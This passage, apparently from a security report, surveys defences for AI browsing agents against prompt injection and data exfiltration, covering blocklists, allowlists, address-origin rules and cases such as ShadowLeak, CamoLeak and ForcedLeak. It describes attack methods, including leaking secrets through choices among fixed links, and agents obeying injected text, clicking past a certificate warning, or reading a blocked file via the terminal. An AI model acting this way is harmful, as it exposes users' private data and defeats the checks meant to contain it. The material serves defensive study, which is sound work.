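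Many phishing sites also hide from the companies that compile the lists. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (2026) studied phishing kits, the ready-made packages that criminals use to set up fake sites, and found 600 that blocked visitors from particular network addresses, including those of universities and security companies. Another 284 had no such blocking. A blocked scanner can't load the phishing page, so it collects no evidence for listing the site.

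A site can use the same trick to single out agents. Willison's demonstration against Claude did this using the user-agent, but an agent may be recognisable even if it changes its user-agent. *FP-Agent* (2026) examines whether websites can identify seven browsing agents from their browsers' technical details and how they interact with a page. If a site shows its hostile text only to agents, a scanner that looks like an ordinary browser will find nothing wrong. Even a scanner that saw the text might not list the page, because Safe Browsing covers phishing, malware and unwanted software, and a page that only contains a prompt injection doesn't clearly fit any of these categories.

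List makers can improve their coverage by using known phishing addresses to find related ones. *PhishLumos* (2025) describes a system that takes one phishing address and looks for others from the same campaign. It found 77,391 new addresses, 80.5% of which were later flagged by at least one of 90 security engines. Some of the unflagged addresses may have been harmless, but the system's rules raised no false alarms when tested on popular websites.

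Outside reports also make a large difference to what blocklists detect. In *PhishLang* (2024), Safe Browsing's detection of one evasive type of page rose from 35% to 73% after the researchers reported pages it had missed.

### Whether agents use these checks at all

Chrome shows a full-page warning when a person opens a phishing site on Google's Safe Browsing list. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether eight agents had the same protection by asking each one to summarise a harmless test page that Google keeps on the list.

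Six of the eight agents opened a page on Google's blocklist without showing a warning: ChatGPT agent, Perplexity's Comet, Amazon Nova Act, Google's Project Mariner, Browserbase Director and Browser Use. The other two, Claude for Chrome and Claude Computer Use, showed the warning from the browsers they ran in.

Warnings were missing both when the agent's browser ran on a company's servers, as it did for three of the six agents, and when it ran on the user's computer, as it did for Comet and Nova Act. Browser Use showed no warning even when it controlled the user's installed copy of Chrome. So a developer can't assume that a familiar browser will provide its usual protection when an agent controls it. An agent that fetches pages without a browser has no built-in browser warning, so its developer must add the check to the harness.

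The test used one harmless page, so it would have missed any protection that judges a page by its content. The products may also have changed in the year since, and Muse and the current Dots did not exist at the time. LayerX's results support the finding for Comet. Although its settings showed Safe Browsing as turned on, Comet blocked only 7 of the 100 phishing pages, apparently because those 7 had faulty certificates and not because they were on a blocklist.

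Users may reasonably assume that the agent has made the usual checks. Ukani and colleagues give the example of an agent that follows a link in a phishing email and then asks its user to log in to what looks like their bank. The user's own browser might have shown a warning. *Scamlexity*, a report by the security company Guardio, describes a test in which Comet opened a fake bank page from an email. A Safe Browsing check would not have helped there, because the service had not flagged the page even though it had been online for several days.

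A warning also has to stop the agent. When Browser Use encountered an untrustworthy-certificate warning, the Claude Sonnet model controlling it clicked through to finish its task. Ukani and colleagues cite earlier research finding that most people turn back at browser warnings. For an agent, it is safer if the harness blocks the request so that the model can't click through.

Some developers supply their own lists of permitted or forbidden domains. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) found web agents that use such lists, but people maintain them by hand, and the lists are incomplete.

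### What a clean result is worth

The value of a clean result depends partly on what share of links are malicious. Vumetric's *Google Chrome gets real-time phishing protection later this month* (2024) reports Google's statement that Safe Browsing checked more than 10 billion addresses and files a day and showed more than 3 million warnings. That is about 3 warnings per 10,000 checks, not counting threats Google missed. Among the newly certified websites that Kaur and colleagues examined, about 73 in 10,000 were confirmed scams. An agent that mostly opens well-known sites probably faces a lower risk than that, and one that follows links in unsolicited email probably faces a much higher risk.

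Suppose an agent checks 10,000 links, 50 of them malicious, against a blocklist that catches 40% of the malicious links and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Legitimate | 10 | 9,940 | 9,950 |
| Total | 30 | 9,970 | 10,000 |

Before the check, 0.5% of the links were malicious. Among those that pass, the share is 30 out of 9,970, or 0.3%. For a share *p* of malicious links, a catch rate *c* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the general formula is:

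*p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

A clean result therefore lowers the risk only slightly, while a flag raises it a great deal, since two thirds of the flagged links are malicious. If the catch rate fell to 12.5%, Chrome's initial rate for fraudulent shops, about 44 of the 50 malicious links would pass and a clean result would barely lower the risk at all.

False alarms matter just as much. If the list wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate links, there would be about 100 false alarms for every 20 correct warnings. Users would soon learn to ignore the warnings, and an agent that obeyed them would often fail at ordinary tasks. List makers therefore have good reason to be cautious about flagging sites, even though caution lets more bad sites through.

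An agent should refuse a flagged link, but a clean result means only that nobody had listed the address yet. The result can change within hours, so it makes sense for the agent to check again before submitting a password or a payment.

Even a perfect list of dishonest sites would not have stopped EchoLeak or SearchLeak, which went through Microsoft's own domains.

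## Allowing only listed sites

An allowlist names the addresses or domains that an agent may use, and the harness blocks everything else. This keeps the agent from opening a fraudulent shop that went online an hour ago, or from reaching a server that an attacker has just set up to collect stolen data. A blocklist would allow both until someone added them. The drawback of an allowlist is that the agent also can't reach any honest site that nobody thought to add.

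### What to put on the list

An entry can name one host, such as help.example.com, or a registrable domain and everything under it. Listing a whole domain takes less work. Salesforce, a business software company that sells AI agents, lets administrators cover all of a domain's subdomains with one wildcard entry, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. But a wildcard also covers every subdomain the owner creates later, and one for github.io would cover the pages of many unrelated people. *Silent Egress* identifies another risk, subdomain takeover, in which an attacker gains control of a name under a reputable domain. Listing exact hosts avoids most of these problems, but the agent is blocked when a site moves its login page to a new host.

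*Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes a test environment for coding agents in which a proxy enforces a separate list of allowed domains for each task. The proxy can identify the host a connection goes to but not what the connection carries, so allowing a domain allows the whole service. A rule about particular pages has to be applied earlier, in software that handles the full address before encryption hides the path and query string.

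A list can also set separate permissions for reading and writing. An agent that plans a dinner needs to read a recipe site and fill a basket at a grocery shop, but it has no reason to type anything on the recipe site. *Prismata* (2026) applies the same idea within a page. A shopping agent can read the customer reviews, but the software prevents it from clicking anything in them. Read-only access still lets the agent send data to a site, because the site receives whatever the model put in the query string.

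The developer also has to decide whether to use the same list for every task. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents under tight restrictions, does so. Its list has 205 domains that developers commonly need and is adapted from the default list for Anthropic's Claude Code on the web. A list written for a single task can be much shorter, but a person or program has to write it before the agent reads any untrusted text. Otherwise, a hostile page could influence which sites are included.

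In *Prismata*, a separate model receives only the task and decides which sources of content the agent needs. *ceLLMate* (2025) has website developers write possible policies for their own sites, and a model then picks the ones that fit the user's request. The best models picked correctly a little over 94% of the time, so up to one task in 17 runs under the wrong policy.

### Where to enforce it

The weakest place for the list is the model's own instructions, because a model that has started to obey a hostile page may disregard them. A check inside a tool works regardless of what the model has read, but it covers only that tool. By default, Google's programming tool Antigravity blocks the model's file reader from opening certain files, including one where developers often store passwords. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* shows the model being blocked in this way and then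 reading the file through the terminal.

A network rule covers every program in the agent's environment. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes such a design for Kubernetes, a system that companies use to run software across many servers. The design blocks all traffic except to a few hosts, typically including the one that serves the model. It lists these hosts by name because outside services often change their numerical addresses. The compartments where the agent runs code usually get no outside access. If a task needs the internet, the traffic goes through a proxy that inspects it, and a person has to approve it.

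Network rules also miss some traffic. When a model vendor runs web search or code execution on its own servers, the requests never cross the developer's network. *Who Grades the Agent?* blocks those features by default for this reason. A proxy around the agent also can't stop the user's browser or a chat app from loading an image in the agent's reply. Many of the documented leaks happened this way, so the software that displays the reply needs its own list of allowed sites.

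### The Silent Egress experiment

*Silent Egress*, published by four eBay researchers in February 2026, compares these places directly. The researchers built an agent that automatically loads a preview of any link the user mentions. It ran on qwen2.5:7b, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, very small by current standards. The user always asked the agent to summarise a page. The model's context contained an invented secret, and the page contained an instruction to send that secret to the attacker's server.

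The researchers varied three things:

- where on the page the instruction stood (the title, the hidden description, the body or the text of a link),
- whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects,
- and whether the instruction asked for the secret in one request or in four pieces.

That makes 16 combinations, and they ran each one 30 times, for 480 runs.

The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 runs, or 88%. In 95% of the successful attacks, the user saw a harmless-looking reply. The agent never contacted the server in 120 separate runs with harmless pages, so it wasn't sending requests at random. Instructions that called for a single request worked at least 97% of the time, wherever they were placed. Those that called for four pieces worked between 60% and 90% of the time, probably because the small model failed to follow all the steps.

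To measure how early a secret gets out, the paper defines Leak@k:

*Leak@k = runs in which at least one of the first k outgoing requests contains sensitive data ÷ all runs*

A request counts as a leak even if it contains only a fragment of the secret. If the first leak comes in the first request in four of 10 runs and in the second request in another two, Leak@1 is 40% and Leak@2 is 60%. The measure matters for filters that inspect requests one by one, because when Leak@1 is low, such a filter would find little in the first request.

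Leak@1 was 96.7% when the instruction asked for a single request and 26.3% when the secret was sent in pieces. The researchers take this as evidence that splitting a secret hides it from simple filters. But they report a Leak@3 of 15.8% for the same split-secret runs, which can't be right, because checking more requests can't find fewer leaks. About 77% of those runs also reached the attacker's server, which doesn't match either leak rate, since any fragment should count under the definition. The researchers' software may have looked for larger pieces of the secret than the definition requires. This doesn't affect the 88% figure, which comes from the attacker's server log.

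To compare the defences, the researchers ran one of the 16 combinations 30 times under each defence. In that combination, the instruction was in the body of a page that the agent opened directly, and the secret was to be sent in one request.

| Defence | Model tried to send data | Data got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the model's instructions | 67% | 67% |
| Markers around text from the web | 100% | 100% |
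| Warning and markers | 57% | 57% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Rules about suspicious-looking addresses | 83% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking strings | 0% | 0% |
| All of these | 0% | 0% |

The model followed instructions from web content in two thirds of the runs, despite the warning never to do so. Adding markers to the warning seems to help a little, but the difference is three runs out of 30, which could easily be chance.

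The allowlist contained three hosts of an invented company and example.com, and the researchers deliberately chose an attacker's domain that was clearly outside it. Any working allowlist would block that domain, so the perfect score confirms that the check ran and blocked the request even though the model tried to send the secret every time. The test doesn't measure how often an attacker could get data out through a listed site.

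The results for the filters at the bottom of the table are harder to interpret. A filter that acts after the model has written an address shouldn't change how often the model tries, yet attempts fell to 23% with one filter and to zero with the other. The paper suggests that the model avoids random-looking strings when a filter checks for them, but it's unclear how the model could detect the filter. The test was also easy for the rules about suspicious-looking addresses, because they blocked any address containing the word "collect", and the paper's example attack used that word. Even with no leaks in 30 runs, the true leak rate could be as high as about 10%.

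The researchers acknowledge that they made the attack easy, with the secret in plain view and almost no other instructions. They also tested only one small model. But written warnings don't seem to work on newer models either. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested browser agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page, and a note on the page led the agent to approve an outsider's request for access to the user's account. In the other, the page led the agent to send the account's billing events to an outside address. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in all 73 runs.

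Hossen then told Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorise such an approval. The attack still worked in 7 of 10 runs. The attack worked in only 1 of 10 runs on another version of the pages, which had more explicit labels. A developer who had tested only that version would have thought the instruction was a good defence.

### How listed sites let data out

Silent Egress tested its allowlist against an attacker whose domain was obviously not on the list. Real attackers can look for ways to send data out through the listed sites, and researchers have demonstrated several.

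An attacker can get around a list of allowed sites by taking over a domain that is already on it. In 2025 the security company Noma found a vulnerability called ForcedLeak in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. Anyone could submit text through a public sales enquiry form, and the agent could later treat that text as instructions when an employee asked about the enquiry. Salesforce's content security policy should have stopped the agent's output from sending customer data to an outside server. But according to a Noma statement quoted by Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce, one of the domains on the policy's list had expired and was for sale. Whoever bought that domain would have controlled a destination that the policy allowed.

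Noma reported this on 28 July 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. Salesforce recovered the domain, and on 8 September it began to enforce a list of trusted URLs for its agents, so that they can't send output anywhere else. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the company as saying the list will stop agents from calling or generating malicious links. Salesforce thus responded to a badly kept allowlist with a stricter one, which also needs upkeep. TechNadu notes that the list's entries apply across a customer's whole Salesforce system, so an administrator who adds a site for another purpose also opens it to the agents.

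An attacker could steal data from Google's Antigravity without taking over anything. Its agent has a browser with an allowlist, and the default list included a service that lets anyone create an address and read every request sent to it. Developers use such services for testing, which is presumably why it was on the list. PromptArmor put hidden text on a web page that posed as a programming guide, and the agent sent passwords and private code to an address on that service. Willison (2025) drew attention to PromptArmor's report on 25 November in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*.

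This worked only if the user had set up the browser feature, but PromptArmor found three other leaks that didn't depend on it. Google already warned users about data leaks when they first opened the program, so PromptArmor published without reporting the problem privately beforehand. According to Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, Google started a public page of known issues only after researchers began to report them.

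Users can open the list and delete the entry themselves. It is less clear whether Google has removed it from the default list. Agentpedia, an unofficial guide, said it was still there in March 2026. Removing it would block only one way for data to leak. In June, *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, 2026) described another leak from Antigravity, in a setting where the program displays images directly in the chat.

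For each site on the list, it is useful to ask whether a stranger can read what the agent sends there. Strangers can read data sent to the testing service. They could also read data sent to the Google domain in the Superhuman leak, where an attacker's form stored it, and to the Microsoft domain in EchoLeak, which forwarded requests to any address.

Data can also get past an allowlist through an open redirect, a page on some trusted sites that forwards visitors to whatever address the link specifies. *Silent Egress* gives this as a reason allowlists are harder to use in practice than in its own test. The redirects in its experiment led the agent to the hostile page, so they did not test whether data could leave this way. Published cases of agents leaking data through open redirects are hard to find, though the weakness is old and common.

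Developers can block redirects to unlisted sites by turning off automatic redirects in the fetching software and comparing each new address with the list before requesting it. This works because the agent's software makes every request in the chain. It wouldn't have helped in EchoLeak, where Microsoft's server made the last request.

Harm can also happen entirely on a listed site. The unwanted approvals in Hossen's experiment happened on the user's own service, which a fixed allowlist would probably include. A list drawn up for the task might have prevented those in the first scenario, because an agent that only has to summarise one page doesn't need to open the account's approval screen. It wouldn't have helped in the second, where the user had asked the agent to complete the setup.

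Hossen stopped both with a list of permitted actions. Before the agent started, the service received the exact approvals that the user's task authorised, and it rejected everything else. The agents still sent the unwanted request in all 70 attack runs, but the service refused it each time. The service also completed all 73 requests that the user had asked for. The service was simulated, and real services would have to add this check before agents could benefit.

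### The same-origin policy and the agent

Browsers have had a version of this problem for about 30 years. A person may have a bank's site and a hostile site open at the same time, and the hostile site's scripts must not be able to read the bank's page. The same-origin policy prevents scripts on one origin from reading pages from another.

An agent can carry data from one site to another without breaking the browser's same-origin policy. It can read a bank's page as the user would, then type what it read into another site. The browser doesn't block this because no script has crossed the boundary between the sites. In January 2026, Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* urged developers to extend the same-origin policy to agents.

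Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven browsers with built-in AI in January and February for *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. They examined what the AI could read and do, especially with iframes, which are pages embedded in other pages, such as advertisements. ChatGPT Atlas in its agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet read iframes from other origins. Brave, Edge and Firefox did not, but their AI could do much less for the user.

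The researchers completed a theft of data across origins only in Atlas. The other three browsers had the necessary abilities but refused the simple injected instructions that the researchers tried. OpenAI declined the report, saying it lacked a full prompt injection attack. Many sensitive sites also forbid other pages from embedding them, so the more realistic danger is probably a hostile advertisement that gets the agent to hand over text from the surrounding page. The paper recommends that users avoid these browsers for now. On their project page, Roesner and Kohlbrenner only advise caution.

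### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Google Chrome draws up two allowlists for its agent for each task, which Parker (2025) calls Agent Origin Sets in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*. The agent may read content from read-only origins, and may also click and type on read-writable ones. If an iframe's origin is in neither set, the browser doesn't show its content to the model, so the agent doesn't see most advertisements.

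An origin gets onto the list in a few steps:

1. The model that plans the task proposes to open a page on a new origin.
2. A separate check judges whether that origin is relevant to what the user asked for. It uses a variant of the User Alignment Critic, a model that reviews the agent's plans without reading web pages.
3. If the model wrote the address itself, a fixed rule also requires it to be a known public address.
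4. Chrome adds the origin and opens the page.

The same check runs when a page moves to a new origin by itself. Neither the planning model nor the text of a web page can add an origin on its own. In effect, one model writes an allowlist for another. The user doesn't write the list, although the agent can also use pages that the user has chosen to share.

For the dinner, Chrome might make the recipe site read-only and the grocery shop read-writable. A hostile comment under the recipe could still make the agent add the wrong things to the basket. But it couldn't make the agent open the user's email, as long as the check classified email as unrelated to buying groceries.

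This protection depends on Chrome judging relevance correctly, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that Google hasn't explained how Chrome does this or how well the decision holds up against malicious input. Keeping web text away from the deciding model removes the most direct attack, but it also leaves the model knowing little about the site it is approving. It may have no way of telling that a relevant site has been hacked.

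The sets also don't control which data moves between permitted sites. Parker explains that data from the readable origins can go only to the writable ones. If a user asks the agent to answer a question on a public forum with details from an email, the task legitimately involves both sites, and the sets don't stop the agent from posting the wrong email.

The first version Google launched tracked only the read-writable set, which may explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found Chrome reading iframes from other origins a few weeks later. In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) still describes limiting the agent to origins relevant to the task, but doesn't say whether Chrome now enforces the read-only set.

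### Following the data between sites

A browser can track where each piece of data came from instead of deciding in advance which sites belong to a task. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) begins by measuring how often agents carry private data across origins. In the tests, agents used a page with private data, such as a bank account or an inbox, and then visited another page containing an injected instruction to reveal that data. Nearly all the pages were imitations of real sites.

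ChatGPT Atlas wrote the exact private data into the second page in about two thirds of 150 runs. With hand-written injections, BrowserOS, an open-source browser, running on GPT-5.4, leaked in at least 81% of runs on imitation Google Forms pages, but in at most 42% on imitation Reddit pages. Injections that another model had refined over repeated attempts raised the Reddit figure to as much as 73%. Forms may be riskier because the attacker controls everything on a form but only a post or comment on Reddit, or because typing personal details into a form seems normal.

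Some leaks happened without an attacker. When a page contained an iframe with private data and the user asked the agent to write a summary of the whole page into a text box, the agent included the private data every time. The researchers saw no such leaks when the agents visited two separate, harmless pages one after the other.

Wang and colleagues then built SOPGuard, a safeguard that labels everything the agent reads with its origin. A summary inherits the labels of the pages that went into it. When the agent is about to type something whose label doesn't match the current page, SOPGuard stops and asks the user. SOPGuard has the model identify which pages each piece of text came from, because labeling text with every page visited so far would interrupt people constantly. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 did this very accurately, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini made more mistakes.

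In the original tests, SOPGuard reduced violations to zero with no measurable loss in completed tasks, and increased running time by 2% to 6%. The violation rate was zero partly because a transfer that the user approves doesn't count as a violation. The tests show that SOPGuard catches the transfers, but they didn't measure how many a tired user would approve. Attacks designed to confuse the labelling raised the violation rate slightly.

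*SPIDES* (2026) objects that SOPGuard's questions get in the way of agents meant to work alone, and that it misses attacks within one origin, such as text on a shopping site that gets the agent to buy something there with a saved card. *SPIDES* proposes deciding for each piece of data which origins may receive it, so that the browser can permit or refuse most transfers without asking. But a single origin can hold the site operator's own text, strangers' reviews and private messages, and only the operator knows which is which. So this approach, like *ceLLMate*, works best if websites help, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner worry about how much work that puts on web developers.

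### What a list costs and which agents can afford it

Some tasks need sites that nobody can list in advance. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find an email from their boss and do whatever it says. The paper is about agents that fix all their steps before they start, but an agent with a list of allowed sites for each task has the same problem. Nobody can know which sites the task needs until the agent has read the email, and by then it has also read any emails strangers have sent.

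When a site isn't on the list, the harness can refuse access or ask the user. *Permission Denied* refuses with only an error message, and the agent has to manage without the site. Asking lets the task continue, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite research showing that frequent permission requests wear people down until they stop paying attention. Many users also couldn't judge whether to approve a request. In an example from *Silent Egress*, the agent describes a request as a connectivity check, which sounds routine whether or not it's an attack.

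Upkeep is the least visible drawback of an allowlist. Someone has to notice when a listed domain expires, when a service starts to accept data from the public, and when an old entry is no longer needed. Long default lists are the most likely to become outdated because the people who rely on them didn't write them and may never have looked at them.

An agent that does one job can work within these limits because it doesn't need the rest of the web. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes an agent that copies customer records from one system into Salesforce, and recommends restricting its network access to those two domains. Such a list can be enough to prevent data theft if strangers can't read what the agent sends to either service, the developer checks redirects, and the program displaying the agent's replies follows the same list. However, hostile text in a customer record could still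 make the agent write something false into Salesforce.

A coding agent is a middle case. It can do most of its work with a few hundred domains, but many of the services programmers use are built for uploading and sharing content. Each of those services needs closer review than checking whether its domain is on the list.

An allowlist for all browsing would defeat the purpose of a personal assistant such as Muse or Dots, because people want it to find the small shop or obscure forum post that they didn't know about. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* describes a general trade-off in which an agent that may read arbitrary sources is more useful than one limited to a predefined set, but easier to attack. The developer can still leave reading open and let the assistant fill in forms only on a short list of sites that the user has named or approved. But opening a page sends the site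 an address that the model may have written, so open reading is safe only if something checks the address itself.

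## Checking the exact address and where it came from

A check on the address itself only has to establish whether the address could contain something private, so it can ignore who owns the site. If a crawler recorded the address of a newspaper article last month, that address can't contain an email that arrived this morning, no matter what instructions the model has read since. But an address the model has just written could contain anything the model has seen.

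Checking the exact address and its origin covers leaks that allowlists miss. The addresses in EchoLeak and SearchLeak were on permitted domains, but they contained data stolen during the attack, so they could not have existed beforehand. An open redirect can forward stolen data only if the model first writes that data into the link, which makes the link new too.

Developers can recognise new addresses by comparing each one with a record of the public web, as OpenAI does, or by checking whether it came from the user, a search result, a fetched page or the model, as Anthropic does.

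### OpenAI's index of public addresses

Adrian Spânu and Thomas Shadwell explained the rule for OpenAI in January 2026. The company gives the technical details in a paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. The rule works as follows:

1. A crawler, which is software that scans public pages as a search engine does, records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
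2. When an agent is about to load an address automatically, the harness looks for exactly that address in the crawler's index.
3. If the address is there, the agent loads it. The same applies to images.
4. If it isn't, the harness either tells the agent to try a different website or shows the user a warning before anything opens.

The crawler must be isolated from users. If the index also collected addresses from chats, it would fill up with private links that people had pasted. An address containing stolen data could also fail the check once, enter the index, and pass the next time.

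The whole address has to match. Suppose the crawler has recorded the order page from the first section, `https://help.example.com/orders/status`, without a query string. The agent can load that page, but not the same page with `?number=4471` at the end. The harness can't determine whether 4471 is an order number or the last digits of someone's bank card, so it treats the address as unverified.

Many legitimate pages fail this test, because a public index is unlikely to contain an article published a minute ago, a list of shoes filtered by size, or a booking confirmation. OpenAI's post gives no figure for how often this happens, but it is probably common for shopping agents, because shops tend to put search terms and filters in the query string. If too many ordinary addresses are missing from the index, users may learn to ignore the warnings, a risk that OpenAI raises about allowlists.

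Addresses that the user pastes into the chat are an exception. Rehberger writes on Embrace The Red that, as he understands it, ChatGPT treats them as safe for the rest of that chat. This makes sense for preventing leaks, since the model didn't write the address, but the user may have copied it from a scam email.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) calls the mechanism Safe Url and describes it as a backstop. The model refuses to go along with most attacks that OpenAI knows of, and Safe Url is for the rest. It also covers navigation in the Atlas browser, and searches and navigation in Deep Research, ChatGPT's research mode. Rehberger still worries that new features will lack the check, because the OpenAI developers who build them may not know it exists. ChatGPT's Mac and iPhone apps both once lacked it.

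Outside evidence on how well ChatGPT prevents leaks is limited. *The Framing Gap* reports that ChatGPT leaked nothing in 48 valid trials. The same attacks had succeeded up to 100% of the time when the researchers ran them against the model through OpenAI's programming interface (API). The researchers couldn't see inside ChatGPT, so they don't attribute the result to Safe Url or any other safeguard. With only 48 trials, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 6%.

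### Anthropic's rule for web_fetch

Claude opens web pages with a tool called web_fetch. Under Anthropic's rule, the tool can open an address only if it has already appeared in the conversation somewhere other than Claude's own output, so an address that Claude composed itself fails. This check doesn't require an index of the web.

Willison, who was impressed by this design, says the Claude chat app can open only addresses that exactly match one the user entered or Claude's search tool returned. If a hostile page instructs Claude to add the user's recent answers to an address and open it, the software blocks the request, however persuasive the page is.

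The rule is looser for developers who build their own agents on Claude's API. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, documentation from the time of Claude Opus 4.6, says Claude can also open links from pages it has already fetched and addresses returned by tools the developer runs. It warns that some risk remains and advises developers to use web_fetch only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive. *網頁擷取工具*, a newer Chinese edition, says all these sources are still on by default, but developers can switch each one off.

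The newer edition also describes how an address the model wrote can pass the check. A developer's tool may run code that Claude wrote and return the output. If the code prints an address that Claude put in it, the address comes back as a tool result and counts as permitted. An error message that quotes Claude's text can have the same effect. Anthropic doesn't accept addresses from its own code execution tool, but developers have to exclude addresses from their own tools.

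| Where the address came from | ChatGPT | Claude chat app | Claude API by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's message | Opens | Opens | Opens |
| A search result | Opens if it is in the public index | Opens | Opens |
| A link on a fetched page | Opens if it is in the public index | Refused since a fix in 2026 | Opens, unless the developer switches this off |
| The model | Opens if it is in the public index | Refused | Refused |

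When an address isn't in OpenAI's index, ChatGPT looks for another route or warns the user.

The two rules restrict different tasks. Claude can open an article published a minute ago if its search tool finds it, while ChatGPT may have to wait for the crawler to reach it. ChatGPT can open a well-known page directly if the model has memorized its address, and it can follow links from one public page to another, but Claude's chat app has to search for each page first.

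Anthropic adds limits that don't depend on where an address came from. The tool rejects addresses longer than 250 characters, which leaves less room for stolen text. According to the newer documentation, it also rejects any address that seems to contain a password or API key, unless the secret appears in the developer's instructions or the user's own message. Developers can also cap the number of fetches, but there is no cap by default.

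### How a choice among fixed addresses can leak data

Both rules make it hard for the model to write a secret into an address. But the model can still choose among existing addresses, and its choice can reveal information about the user. Suppose a weather site has had the same eight regional pages for years. When an agent opens one of them, the site's operator can tell which region the user probably lives in, although nothing in the address is private.

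A choice among *n* equally likely options conveys log₂ *n* bits of information, so a choice among eight pages conveys 3 bits. If the agent makes *k* independent choices, it conveys *k* log₂ *n* bits. Ten such choices among eight pages convey 30 bits, in principle enough to single out one person among a billion.

An attacker can extract a user's private data by supplying a set of addresses and getting the agent to choose among them according to that data. Researchers have demonstrated such leaks in assistants from OpenAI, GitHub and Anthropic.

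OpenAI's case began with a simpler leak, which the security company Radware describes in its report *ShadowLeak*. The attack targeted Deep Research when it was connected to a user's Gmail. The attacker sent the user an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asked for research on their emails, the agent took an employee's name and home address from another message and sent them to the attacker's server inside a web address. The user did not click anything or see anything unusual.

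The model rejected Radware's first attempts as malicious, and once searched the web for the suspicious address instead of opening it. Radware eventually reached a 100% success rate. OpenAI reprints part of one such email and says it worked 50% of the time in testing. The two may have tested different versions, but even at 50%, an attacker could send more emails. ChatGPT already restricted where images could load from, but Radware saw no comparable restriction on the pages the agent could open.

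Radware reported the problem on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. After the fix, ChatGPT would open an address only as it had received it and refused to add anything to it.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* shows why it wasn't enough to stop ChatGPT from altering addresses. The attacker's email contained a set of ready-made addresses, and ChatGPT leaked the data through which ones it opened. Radware also found that a file the user shared with ChatGPT could plant instructions in its memory that made it leak data in later chats. OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT from using memory after it had used a connected account such as Gmail in the same chat, but not from using a connected account after memory.

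Radware reported ZombieAgent on 26 September, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data pilfering attack* (2026), ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the link is in a well-known public index or the user entered it in the chat. Six weeks later, Spânu and Shadwell described checking the index as OpenAI's general rule for automatic loading.

The index makes such an attack harder, because the attacker's pages have to be public and the crawler has to find them first. But Rehberger notes that the owner of a site with enough indexed pages could still learn something from which ones the agent opens, and that OpenAI acknowledges this in its paper. Even so, he considers the rule a significant improvement.

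GitHub had the same problem with images, even though it cryptographically signed their addresses. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* concerns Copilot Chat, an assistant for programmers on GitHub's website. The site's content security policy blocked images from outside GitHub, so GitHub fetched them through its own proxy, Camo, which accepted only addresses that GitHub had signed. Copilot couldn't forge a signature, so it couldn't make up a working address containing stolen data.

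But anyone could have GitHub sign addresses in advance. The researcher did this for a set of invisible images and put them in a hidden comment on a proposed code change, with instructions for Copilot. When another user asked Copilot about the change, the choice and order of the images revealed text from that user's private projects. In the demonstration, this text included the description of an undisclosed security flaw. Legit Security rates the Copilot vulnerability 9.6 out of 10 for severity. By 14 August 2025, GitHub had turned off all images in Copilot Chat to fix it.

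In July 2026, Claude's web_fetch tool could also open links on pages it had already fetched. Willison reports that Ayush Paul built a site that gave Claude a series of links to follow, presented as a login step for AI assistants. The sequence of links Claude followed revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic paid no reward, saying it had already found the problem internally. It fixed the problem by stopping web_fetch from following links on fetched pages.

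Since the fix, if a news article links to the study it reports on, Claude has to search for the study instead of opening the link, and may not find it. The newer API documentation still lists fetched pages as a permitted source of addresses, so a developer whose agent handles private data should consider switching that source off.

### Limiting repeated requests

Rehberger suggests two further restrictions on ChatGPT. It could keep a copy of each page for a few minutes and reuse it, so that a second visit sends no new request. Or it could refuse to open the same full address more than once in a session. Either would prevent an attacker from reusing a few addresses to spell out a long secret. Some data could still leak, especially if the attacker has many pages in the index. At the time, Rehberger hadn't checked whether OpenAI already did something similar.

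Such limits work only if the software compares addresses strictly. In CamoLeak, browser caching of images didn't stop the attack, because Copilot could change the end of a signed address and the image would still load. A rule that requires an exact match with a public index would block those variants.

OpenAI also offers an optional Lockdown Mode, in which ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. An attacker can still put instructions on a page, but can't see which pages ChatGPT reads afterwards.

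Most people would find OpenAI's Lockdown Mode too restrictive for everyday use. According to its help page, the setting turns off Deep Research and agent mode, may remove images from answers, and can leave users with outdated search results. It doesn't restrict network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and data can still leak through connected apps. OpenAI recommends it for people and organisations that handle sensitive data. They can turn it off for a single chat, which is convenient, but tasks that need the live web may then run without its protection.

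### AgentTell: leaks without an attacker

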